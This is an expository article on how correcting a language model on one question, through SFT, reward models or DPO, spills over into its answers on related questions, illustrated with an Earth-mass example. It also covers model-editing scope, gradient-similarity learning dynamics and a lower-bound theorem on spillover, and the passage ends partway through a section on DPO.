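# How correcting a language model on one question changes its answers to related questions

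## What a correction is and which answers it ought to change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give wrong answers, and their developers fix many of these by further training. A correction is someone's judgement that an answer is wrong, or worse than another answer to the same prompt, which the developer uses to adjust the model. A correction usually affects answers to other prompts too, because the model uses the same large set of numbers to produce every answer and doesn't store each answer separately. After a correction on the mass of the Earth, a model might also give a better figure for the Earth's density, keep giving the old one, or start to get the mass of Mars wrong.

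Whether a change in a related answer is a success or a fault depends on which answers the correction ought to have changed. Deciding that is harder than it looks, even for a single number.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given the tokens so far it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

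P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a modern model has billions to trillions of them. They get their first useful values in pretraining, when an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, which opens a course on the later stages of training.

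A model at this stage continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models had the fact, and further training changed which of the many possible continuations came out.

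Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much the Earth weighs. The model has written "The Earth weighs about 6 × 10" and the exponent comes next. It assigns a probability of 60 percent to 22 and 30 percent to 24, with the rest spread over other options. It writes 6 × 10²² kg, then adds two sentences on how physicists worked out the figure. The true value is close to 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so the model's answer is about a hundred times too small and slightly less than the mass of the Moon.

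### Three routes into the weights

The most direct repair is to write out the answer the model should have given: "The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kg." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then does with this prompt and answer what pretraining did with the text of the web. It minimises

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the written answer. The only way to make L smaller is to make those tokens more probable.

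Often nobody writes anything. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, which is less work, since (as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out) telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Developers can use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. They fit the scores to the picks by way of the formula

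P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points corresponds to an 88 percent chance of winning. The language model then generates answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high scorers more probable. A penalty on the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones limits how far the model can move.

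Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model for reference and minimises

−log σ( β log [P(w) / P_ref(w)] − β log [P(l) / P_ref(l)] ),

where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, P_ref the probability under the frozen copy and β a constant that the developer chooses. In words, training has to raise the preferred answer, measured against where it started, by more than it raises the rejected one. Lowering both will do, if the rejected answer falls further.

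A rater's choice between two answers gives limited information about them. Some developers ask for degrees of preference, on a scale of five or eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert, the early work with the eight-point scale, and some later work, reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. The preferred answer can also be wrong, because the rater is asked only which of the two is better. If the correct mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kg and the two answers are 6 × 10²² kg and 6 × 10²³ kg, a careful rater would choose the second, and training would then favour a mass that is ten times too small.

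The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers provide even less information, just one answer and one verdict on it. Some companies train future models on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models.

### Corrections that leave the weights alone

A user who types "No, it's 10²⁴" has also corrected the model, in the ordinary sense of the word, and the next answer will probably give the right figure. The weights have not changed, however. The user's reply is now part of the prompt, which later tokens depend on, but in a fresh conversation the exponent 22 is exactly as likely as it was before. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) called deployed models "static artifacts" for this reason in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, and noted that answers do not always follow the prompt anyway. Feedback given in the prompt also has to be included in every future prompt.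 In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) observe that as the feedback accumulates, the prompts take more compute to run and it gets harder to work out which items are relevant to the question.

Some systems store corrections outside the model instead of training them in. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such system, INLAY, which writes each correction as a row in a table in 5 to 15 milliseconds. Deleting the row undoes the correction, and when no row applies, the output is bit-for-bit the same as before. This design requires a scope classifier, a component that decides for every incoming question whether a stored correction applies. When a correction is trained in, no identifiable part of the system determines whether a given answer changes.

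Putting a correction in the prompt and seeing which other answers change is at best a rough guide to what training on it would change. The evidence comes from a study of character traits rather than facts, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). Hunter, Terry and colleagues took 24 traits, such as cooperation and risk affinity, and tried to strengthen each one in four ways: with an instruction at the start of the prompt, with eight examples in the prompt, with SFT on fifty examples, and with a form of reinforcement learning. The first two leave the weights unchanged. Each time, they measured what happened to the other traits. The side effects of the instruction matched those of SFT moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation). For the eight examples, the correlation was 0.67 in a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base,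 but only 0.16 in the chatbot version of the same model, which makes the examples close to useless for predicting the side effects of training a finished chatbot.

### One correction, five readings

Suppose, then, that the developer trains on the new answer about the Earth. Set the two answers side by side:

- "The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²² kg", with two sentences of explanation
- "The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kg."

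The second answer has a different exponent, uses "mass" instead of "weighs", and is much shorter. Both answers use kilograms, which might or might not matter. A person who knew only these two answers could think of at least five explanations for what the correction was for, each with different consequences for four other questions.

| What the correction meant | Mass of Mars | Density of the Earth | Earth–Moon mass ratio | Weight of a loaf of bread |
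|---|---|---|---|---|
| This one number was wrong | Leave it | Recompute from the new mass | Recompute: about 81, not 0.8 | Leave it |
| The model's exponents for heavenly bodies are two too low | Raise it a hundredfold | Recompute from the new mass | Leave it: the two errors cancel | Leave it |
| Use kilograms | Give it in kilograms | Use kg per cubic metre, not grams per cubic centimetre | Leave it: a ratio has no unit | 0.8 kg, not 800 g |
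| Distinguish mass from weight | Write "has a mass of" | Leave it | Keep the number, watch the wording | "A mass of 800 g", or a weight in newtons |
| Be brief | Cut the answer | Cut the answer | Cut the answer, working included | Cut the answer |

The first two readings both concern the facts, and they disagree about Mars and about the Earth–Moon ratio. If only the Earth's figure was wrong, Mars should stay at 6.4 × 10²³ kg and the ratio of the Earth to the Moon should jump by a factor of a hundred. If the model's exponents are off across the whole solar system, Mars should jump and the ratio should stay, because the mistake in the Earth's mass and the mistake in the Moon's divide out. No amount of staring at the correction will decide between them. Asking the model for the mass of the Moon would. (There is also a looser version of the second reading, on which the exponents are unreliable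 in no particular direction. It calls for checking every large number and says nothing about which way to move it.)

The last three readings are about how the model answers, so they apply to many more questions. Unlike a planet's mass, a habit of brevity is relevant to questions about bread and to letters of condolence, because every answer has a length.

Most people would choose the first reading because they know that the number mattered and that the corrector just happened to write a short sentence. But the SFT loss has one term for each token, and nothing in it distinguishes the exponent as the error being corrected. Training raises the probability of 24, but also of "mass" after "The Earth's", of "kg" after the number, and of stopping after one sentence. If the correction had been a choice between the two answers, the data would show only that the second was preferred.

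### Scope, entailment and similarity

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the usual terms for this problem in 2022. They call a targeted change to a model an edit, and define its scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. In their example, an edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the UK PM?". Its scope includes rephrasings of that question. It also includes a question about which country has Johnson as its prime minister and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the office, although the right answers to these are not "Boris Johnson". They call inputs like these two, which take some reasoning, hard in-scope examples. Hard out-of-scope examples seem related to the edit, but their answers should not change. For instance, an edit to the class of the ship USS Lawrence should not change the answer about the class of USS Sumner, even though the two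 questions are worded almost identically.

We can sort prompts into three groups. In-scope prompts are those where the correction should apply. On the first reading of the Earth case, these include "What is the mass of the Earth?", the same question in Spanish, and "Is the Earth more massive than the Moon?". Near-scope prompts look related, but the correction should not apply to them, such as a question about the mass of Mars. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the correction, such as a request for a sonnet. Stephan and colleagues introduced these groups for instructions about style. If a user wants only code in reply to Python coding questions, a request for a Queue class in Python is in scope, a question about good C++ libraries is near scope, and a question about the date of the Haitian Revolution is out of scope.

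A near-scope prompt can ask the same thing about a neighbouring subject (the mass of Mars) or something else about the same subject (the length of the Earth's year). *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two for SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues' system, which stores its corrections in an external memory. SERAC preserved 89.3 percent of the old behaviour on questions about neighbouring subjects but only 33.1 percent on unrelated questions about the same subject, probably because its scope classifier relied on the subject's name. Training the classifier on extra counter-examples raised the second figure to 63.4 percent. These results don't show how weights behave under SFT or DPO, which use no scope classifier, but they do show that testing only on neighbouring subjects can make a method look far more precise than it is.

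The most interesting prompts within the scope are the entailed questions, whose right answers follow logically from the corrected fact. The Earth's corrected mass determines the Earth–Moon mass ratio, given the mass of the Moon, and the Earth's density, given its volume of roughly 1.1 × 10²¹ cubic metres. The old mass of 6 × 10²² kg gives a density of about 55 kg per cubic metre, an eighteenth that of water, while the corrected mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kg gives about 5,500. "Would the Earth float in a large enough ocean?" is therefore also an entailed question, and the correction changes its answer from yes to no.

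That question shares hardly a word with "How much does the Earth weigh?", while "How much does Mars weigh?" shares nearly all of its words. Similarity and entailment are different relations, so a method that spreads a correction by similarity will get both prompts wrong. Mitchell and colleagues made many of their out-of-scope questions hard by choosing ones whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were close to that of the question they were editing.

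Density follows from mass only together with a volume, so whether correcting the mass should change the density depends on what else the model would answer. If the model gives 55 kg per cubic metre, consistent with its wrong mass, the density should change, but if it already gives the textbook figure of 5,500, which contradicts that mass, the density should stay the same. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of background beliefs. Two reasoners with different assumptions can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so judging a model's conclusions requires first finding out its assumptions. They knew of no earlier work on editing that had done this.

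Other consequences follow only with some probability, so a correction's scope is less clear for many questions a user might ask than it is for the Earth–Moon ratio. A planet with a mean density twice that of ordinary surface rock is more likely to have a metal core, but it is hard to say how much more likely. Hase and colleagues give the example of telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Most people do not know what probability the model should then give to the species being venomous, and experts may reasonably disagree. If human judgements fall into two camps, neither their average nor the majority vote represents them well.

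### What a single correction leaves open

People cope with all this because they usually know who is correcting them, how reliable that person is, and what the conversation was about. A training example usually has none of that context. Hase and colleagues point to editing datasets that consist of bare pairs, such as "The Space Needle is in" with the answer "London", from which methods are supposed to produce a model with coherent beliefs. This pair is consistent with the tower having moved to London or having always been there, and with Seattle having lost a landmark or now having a different one.

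A correction that only rejects an answer leaves more possibilities open than one that supplies the right answer. In another of Hase and colleagues' examples, learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could mean that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among such possibilities. A thumbs-down on 6 × 10²² kg is similarly ambiguous, because the right answer could be any other number, or the user may have disliked the tone.

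Comparisons hide the reason in much the same way. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) argued that a comparison conveys only limited information about human preferences, and proposed training on written feedback because it conveys more. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that a forced choice discards the rater's state of mind, so a confident pick is recorded the same way as a pick by someone torn between the two answers or indifferent to them. In the Earth example, a rater who chose the second answer for its exponent and one who chose it for its length would have produced identical data, even though they wanted quite different models.

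Linguists call this problem the poverty of the stimulus. A child hears a finite number of sentences that fit many different grammars, yet settles on one. The classic argument concludes that the child must start with strong leanings towards some grammars over others. Researchers have turned this argument into an experiment on language models. They train a model on text that fits several rules equally well, then test it on sentences where the rules predict different answers to see which rule it prefers. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a version with two languages that share a rule of grammar. The model trains first on a language whose text contains evidence for the rule, then on a second language whose text doesn't. If the model prefers the right rule in the second language, that preference has to come from the first.

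A finished chatbot is in a similar position when it is corrected, except that its earlier training consists of trillions of tokens rather than one other language. Where the correction leaves a question open, the outcome depends on the existing model, through the gradients that link one answer to another. Hunter and colleagues applied the same SFT treatment to three models and found that the patterns of side effects had a mean rank correlation of 0.69. The models therefore shared much of the pattern but also differed considerably. Some of the difference may be noise, because each combination was run only once.

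If a model's leanings come from human writing, they might include the good sense that lets people see at once that the exponent was the point, but Hase and colleagues doubt it. Raising the probability of a string by a few steps of training looks a lot like next-token prediction, and they see little reason why next-token prediction should have taught a model how to revise its beliefs. They do mention one finding on the other side, that models in fine-tuning sometimes rely more on the data that has proved more informative.

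Developers can add examples to show which answers a correction should change, instead of relying on good sense. A training set that includes Mars with its mass unchanged counts against the second reading in the table. A few long answers that have nothing to do with planets count against the fifth. Mitchell and colleagues supplied examples that should change and examples that should not for each kind of edit, because the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". Choosing such examples requires someone to decide what the correction was for.

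Until somebody has made that decision, it is better to use a neutral word for the changes. Hunter and colleagues use "spillover" for the change in one trait when a treatment targets another, computed as the score after the treatment minus the score before. Applied to corrections, spillover is any change, wanted or unwanted, that training on some prompts causes in a model's answers to prompts outside the training set. It would include the Earth–Moon ratio going from 0.8 to 81 and the mass of Mars going from 6.4 × 10²³ kg to 6.4 × 10²⁵ kg, although on the first reading the former is a success and the latter a fault. A density that stays at 55 kg per cubic metre is also a fault, but it involves no spillover.

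## Why training on one question moves the answer to another

Shared weights make spillover possible, but they don't explain why a correction about the Earth should affect answers about Mars more than answers about a loaf of bread, or by how much. We can work out both for one small training step. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of such a step into three factors. The formula is only a starting point, because real training takes many steps and the factors change along the way, but it already explains a good deal.

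### One step of training

Take a single token first. Given a prompt x, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities π(x) by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. A training step on the prompt x with the right token y then changes the weights θ to

θ − η ∇L(x, y),

where L is the loss and η the step size. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows.

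Now take another prompt, x′, which played no part in the step. If the step is small, the change in any log-probability on x′ is close to the dot product of two lists: the gradient of that log-probability and the change in the weights. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits on x, and the log-probabilities on x′ depend on the weights only through the logits on x′. Applying the chain rule to both gives

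Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

This is easiest to read from right to left.

G(x, y) is the gap between the model's prediction on the training prompt and the answer it should have given. For the SFT loss, it is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the right token. In the Earth example, with 60 percent on the exponent 22 and 30 percent on 24, G is 0.6 at 22, −0.7 at 24, and small positive numbers elsewhere that add up to 0.1. The minus sign in the formula reverses these signs, so the step raises the logit of 24 and lowers the others, 22 most of all. If the model already gives the right token a probability of 99 percent, the gap at that token is only 0.01 in size and contributes almost nothing.

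K(x′, x), the gradient similarity of the two prompts, is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry is the dot product of one token's logit gradient on x′ with the other token's logit gradient on x. A large positive entry for the pair (24, 24) means that weight changes that raise the logit of "24" after the Earth prompt also raise it after the Mars prompt. If the entry is zero, they do not change it after the Mars prompt, and if the entry is negative, they lower it. Theorists call this table the empirical neural tangent kernel. Ren and Sutherland summarise its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures how strongly two prompts interact but discards the signs of the entries.

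A(x′) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It takes each token's logit change and subtracts the average change over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities on x′. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, which is why it holds only for small steps.

When an answer has several tokens, the model predicts each one during SFT from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland therefore treat the prompt and answer as one sequence and add up the contributions of all the training tokens, so K depends on the answers as well as the prompts. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the larger that token's gap. If the model predicted "weight", for example, "mass" may have as large a gap as the exponent.

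The same formula applies to other kinds of training. DPO has the same A, a similar K and a different G. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to refusals.

### A toy case with two answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers, the exponents 22 and 24, and initially assigns each a probability of 0.5 on every prompt. It represents each prompt by a feature vector, a fixed list of numbers with Euclidean length 1. Training changes only the last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. (Ren and Sutherland use the same kind of model for part of their analysis.) The gradient similarity between two prompts is then the dot product of their feature vectors. Let it be 0.8 for the Earth and Mars prompts and 0.1 for the Earth and bread prompts.

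We train for one step of size 1 on the Earth prompt, with 24 as the right answer. The gap is −0.5 at 24 and 0.5 at 22, so the logit of 24 rises by 0.5 and that of 22 falls by 0.5. The logits are now 1 apart, and the probability of 24 is σ(1) = 0.73. The same step puts the logits 0.8 apart on the Mars prompt and 0.1 apart on the bread prompt.

| Prompt | Similarity to the Earth prompt | Probability of 24 at the start | After one step | When the Earth prompt reaches 0.95 |
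|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Earth | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Mass of Mars | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Weight of a loaf of bread | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The answer for Mars receives most of the correction even though the right exponent for Mars is 23. The calculation does not take into account whether an answer is true.

These are exact figures. The approximate formula gives 0.82 for the Earth and 0.75 for Mars. Both are too high because a step of 1 is large. With a step of 0.1, the approximate and exact values for the Earth differ by less than 0.001.

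The effect also depends on the model's initial confidence about Mars. Suppose it gives 24 a probability of only 2 percent on the Mars prompt. The same step on the Earth prompt more than doubles this, to 4.3 percent, but anyone who asks about Mars will still almost certainly get the old answer. For 24 to become the likelier answer on Mars, training would have to raise its probability on the Earth prompt above 99.2 percent. Spillover can therefore build up in the probabilities for a long time before any answer visibly changes, and gaining the last few points of confidence on the corrected question can do a lot of damage to other answers.

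### What counts as similar

In the toy case we chose the similarities. In a real model they depend on the weights, and nobody sets them directly.

Training on one image can affect the predictions for similar-looking images more than for others. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) trained a small classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After a step on a picture of a 4, the label "4" became more probable for other pictures of a 4 and for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. Its probability hardly changed for a picture of a 0. The size of K changed a lot during training, but the ranking of how strongly the digits affected one another stayed roughly the same for most of it. This stability makes a one-step formula useful for longer training, because the effects of successive steps add up instead of cancelling at random.

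The confusion between 4 and 9 grew over many passes through the data, then faded as the classifier neared its final state. Presumably the labeled 9s in the training set corrected it. A single correction about the Earth includes no examples about Mars that could correct a similar error.

The results for text are less reassuring. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, on each of a set of sentences and measured how each copy's loss changed on all the others. Most of the sentences stated facts about things with invented names, so that the model couldn't have learned them in pretraining. The change in a sentence's loss depended strongly on whether it shared words with the training sentence, but only weakly on whether it shared meaning. For example,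 training on sentences of the form "an A is a B" and "all Bs have a C" barely changed the probability of "an A has a C" or of its negation. The model did much better when they put the facts in the prompt instead.

The loss also changed, though only slightly, on a sentence about frogs and toads hibernating, which had nothing to do with the invented facts.

If Phi-3 is typical, correcting a model on the Earth's mass should easily change its answer about the mass of Mars, and less easily change its answer about whether the Earth would float. Results from one model on artificial sentences can't establish how general this pattern is, but the formula allows it, because one statement can entail another without that link showing up in the gradients that K compares.

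### Rise and fall during SFT

Ren and Sutherland tracked these effects while fine-tuning real language models. They used small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 series, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two public datasets, which pair every prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the preferred answers.

For 500 of the prompts, they also collected responses that SFT would not train on for that prompt. These included the rejected answer, rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, preferred answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words. After every 25 updates, they recorded the average log-probability of each kind of text.

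The preferred answers became steadily more probable. Surprisingly, the probability of the rejected answers, the rephrasings and even the unrelated sentences rose slightly at first, then fell. The probability of scrambled words fell from the start.

The formula suggests why. Early in training, the gap G is large, and training on the preferred answer also raises the probability of any text with similar gradients. Ordinary English sentences resemble each other enough for this to happen. As the preferred answer becomes more probable, the gap shrinks and this effect weakens. The probabilities of all possible texts must still add up to 1, so when the preferred answer gains probability, the other texts together must lose it. Scrambled words have little similarity to the preferred answer, so only this second effect applies to them. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since unrelated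 descriptive sentences peaked earlier than answers taken from other dialogues, which are more like the training data.

During training, the model became more and more likely to answer a prompt with the preferred answer to a different training prompt, although no training example paired the two. The probability of this mismatched answer rose more slowly than that of the right answer. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to the training steps that paired that answer with its own prompt. They hypothesize that this effect causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. If so, after a batch of corrections about planets, a model might give Jupiter's new figure in an answer about Saturn.

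The hypothesis is reasonable, but these experiments fall short of confirming it. They tracked the probabilities of fixed texts, and the probability of any exact text of this length is tiny. In one run, the average log-probability of the preferred answers rose from about −130 to about −90, but e⁻⁹⁰ is still effectively zero. Such a rise shows which way training moves these probabilities, but not how often a model would mix up two answers when it generates freely.

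The 500 prompts came from the training set, so most of these results show how training affected other answers to prompts the models had trained on, not answers to new prompts. Ren and Sutherland repeated the measurements with prompts and answers from the test set and found that the upward push was generally weaker. The difference was largest for the preferred answers, smaller for answers borrowed from other prompts, and smallest for rephrasings.

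In a side result, rephrasings that kept an answer's form but changed its meaning usually had a higher probability than those that kept its meaning but changed its wording. Ren and Sutherland take this as a sign that SFT may respond more to format than to content. The higher probability doesn't show that training raised it more, since those texts may have been more probable to begin with, but the finding agrees with the results for Phi-3.

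### Could a huge model absorb a local correction?

The argument for spillover so far is that a model uses the same weights to answer different prompts, and the gradients of those answers overlap, so a training step along one gradient also changes the other answers.

Most weights in a standard language model take part in every answer. There are exceptions, such as the weights that represent a rare token at the input, which the model uses only when the prompt contains that token.

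The claim of overlap, however, is empirical and could be false. A model has billions of weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. The model should therefore have plenty of room to store a new mass for the Earth without disturbing anything else.

Some measurements support this objection. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the total weight changes from fine-tuning two small language models on different kinds of data, such as Wikipedia text and computer code. The sixteen main directions of change in each weight matrix overlapped by 0.10 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same directions and random directions in a matrix with a thousand rows would score about 0.02. But the cosine between whole updates, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, was 0.001 to 0.006. The paper's explanation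 is that fine-tuning tends to use certain directions whatever the data, and that updates from unrelated data don't otherwise agree. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that a single factual edit left a model's average loss on general text essentially unchanged in all 20 trials.

These results are good evidence that a small correction needn't badly damage a model, but weaker evidence about how it affects the model's answers about Mars. General text contains so few questions about the masses of planets that a model could get all of them wrong after a correction and its average loss would hardly change. Yet near-scope prompts like these are the ones whose gradients are likely to overlap with the correction's.

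A stronger objection is that, in the toy case, some weight change corrects the Earth answer and leaves the Mars answer exactly as it was. This change follows only the part of the Earth feature vector at right angles to the Mars vector. That part has length 0.6, so the weights must move 1.67 times as far as they would along the full vector to change the Earth answer by the same amount. In a model with billions of weights, we could leave the answers to a great many other prompts unchanged in this way, as long as the Earth prompt's gradient isn't a linear combination of theirs.

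Ordinary training doesn't find that solution, though. Gradient descent follows the gradient for the Earth question, which is the shortest route to the new answer, and this changes the Mars answer too. The loss has no term for Mars, so training doesn't favor a longer route that would leave the Mars answer unchanged. A developer has to intervene to use the model's spare capacity.

### A lower bound on spillover

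*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem. The theorem applies to a model that outputs numbers and is fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples, with squared error as the loss. The paper defines spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs over an evaluation set, which can be anything, such as other planets, sonnets or the original training data.

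The important quantity is the tangent-space overlap, which takes two steps to define. First, collect the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples, at the starting weights. All the directions that we can make by combining these gradients form the fine-tuning tangent space. Next, take a direction in this space, move the weights one unit along it, and work out the average squared change in the outputs on the evaluation set, using the gradients there. The smallest value that any direction in the space gives is the square of the overlap, γ². In symbols,

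γ² = min E‖J(x)v‖²,

where J(x) holds the gradients of the outputs on an evaluation input x, E averages over these inputs, and the minimum runs over all directions v of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space. If γ is zero, at least one way of moving the weights for the correction leaves the evaluation set alone, to a first approximation. If γ is large, there is no such way within that space.

The theorem then states that, for small enough corrections,

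spillover ≥ c · (γ‖r‖ / σ)².

Here r is the list of differences between the model's starting outputs and the new targets, so ‖r‖ is the size of the correction. The number σ is the most that a movement of one unit can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant.

The proof first bounds how far the weights must move. Moving them one unit changes the trained outputs by at most about σ, so closing a gap of ‖r‖ takes a movement of at least roughly ‖r‖/σ. Each step of gradient descent is a combination of the gradients on the fine-tuning examples. These gradients hardly change over a short path, so nearly all of the movement stays inside the fine-tuning tangent space. Each unit of movement inside that space changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ in root mean square, so multiplying the distance by γ and squaring gives the bound. The rest of the proof shows that the errors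 from treating the model as linear are smaller than this main term.

In the toy example, suppose a linear model outputs the exponent itself as a single number, with the same feature vectors as before, and the evaluation set contains the Mars and bread prompts in equal parts. Then γ² is the average of 0.8² and 0.1², or 0.325, and σ is 1. Raising the Earth's exponent by 2 raises the exponent for Mars by 1.6 and the one for bread by 0.2. The average squared change is 1.3, which is 0.325 times 2².

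Keeping the weights close to where they started, with a small step size, early stopping or a penalty on movement, may not prevent spillover. The theorem's proof already assumes that the weights stay close, so its result applies in this case. A successful correction has to move the weights some minimum distance, and the shortest path runs along the overlapping directions. In the toy case, the change that left the Mars answer unchanged was the longer one, so a penalty on distance would discourage it.

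### Testing the bound

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on small models with artificial data. One was a linear regression, and another had a single layer of attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different tokens, followed by a small network. They generated two populations of inputs, A and B, and pretrained each model on a mixture of both. They then changed the targets for a few examples from A, fine-tuned each model on these examples, and measured how much its outputs on B changed. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

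In the main experiment, the inputs of each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the experimenters varied how many of the six directions A and B shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, increasing the number of shared directions from zero to six raised average spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The measured tangent-space overlap rose along with spillover. When the experimenters fine-tuned the attention model on changed examples from both populations together, it fitted both well, so B was not simply hard to learn.

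Adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values substantially reduced their total movement in the attention model, but the spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

To test whether distance between inputs could explain the results, they kept the centre of B fixed and spread its points further out, which increased their average distance from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover grew, though it should have dropped if it depended on closeness. This is less surprising than it sounds, at least for the linear model, because a given change in the weights changes the output more when the inputs are larger. The main experiment gives better evidence against distance as the explanation. Both populations are centred on zero and independent of each other, so the average squared distance between a point in A and a point in B is the same whether the populations share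 six directions or none. Spillover in the linear model still differed by a factor of about 60 between those two cases.

We can't conclude much from either experiment about the distances people use for text, such as the distance between embeddings. These distances might follow gradient similarity more closely than raw distance does.

Some related evidence comes from full-sized language models. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) examines 10,000 edits to LLaMA and GPT-J from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements for testing editing methods. Each edit gets an "editability" score, which is higher when the edit conflicts with less of what the model already knows. Low-scoring edits tended to fail and did little damage to other facts, while high-scoring edits succeeded more often and did significantly more damage. We would expect this pattern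 if changing an answer and disturbing related answers involved the same directions, but an edit that fails to change its own target would be unlikely to disturb much else in any case.

### Where the argument runs out

The theorem is about squared error, while SFT minimises a log loss. Its bound also gets weaker as the dataset grows, whether or not the actual spillover does, because γ² is a minimum over directions and adding training examples can only lower it or leave it unchanged. With thousands of corrections, the bound may guarantee almost nothing. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could explain some striking cases in which narrow fine-tuning changed a language model's behaviour broadly, but they say that confirming this would take a more detailed study of real models.

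Both the theorem and the three-factor formula treat the model as nearly linear in its weights, and this fails if training goes on long enough. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, derive a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation, again for squared error. The limit grows with training time. They add a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, which makes the approximation more accurate, but too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuning worse. They also cite earlier work in which the fine-tuning of language models often, but not always, behaved linearly.

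The penalty on movement keeps the model close to linear, which makes the conditions of the spillover theorem more likely to hold, and it doesn't turn the update away from Mars.

The Phi-3 experiment directly tests the linear picture. The dot product of two sentences' gradients is the same in either order, so one small step of plain gradient descent on the first sentence should change the loss on the second by as much as the same size step on the second changes the loss on the first. Matelsky and colleagues found roughly this symmetry in a small image classifier. In Phi-3, influence was generally asymmetric, and the asymmetry did not match the logic of the sentences.

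That could mean that even one training example took Phi-3 outside the range where the linear approximation works. It could also be an effect of the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. The model then no longer moves along the plain gradient, and this breaks the symmetry even for tiny steps. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem assumes ordinary gradient descent, but spillover still tracked the overlap in their experiments, which used Adam. Gradient similarity is therefore a reasonable first guess at which answers will move after a real correction to a large model, but the only way to know is to ask the model about Mars before and after the correction.

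## What differs when the correction is a preference between two answers

SFT makes a single answer more probable. Most methods that train on comparisons between two answers make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, lowering the rejected answer's probability raises the probability of other answers, but not always that of the preferred one.

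### Two pushes instead of one

The effect is easiest to follow in DPO, which trains on the pair itself. Its loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the constant β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer w more than that of the rejected answer l. Ren and Sutherland decompose this loss in the same way as the SFT loss. One small step on the pair changes the log-probabilities of some other text x′ by

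Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · [ K(x′, w) · G(w) − K(x′, l) · G(l) ].

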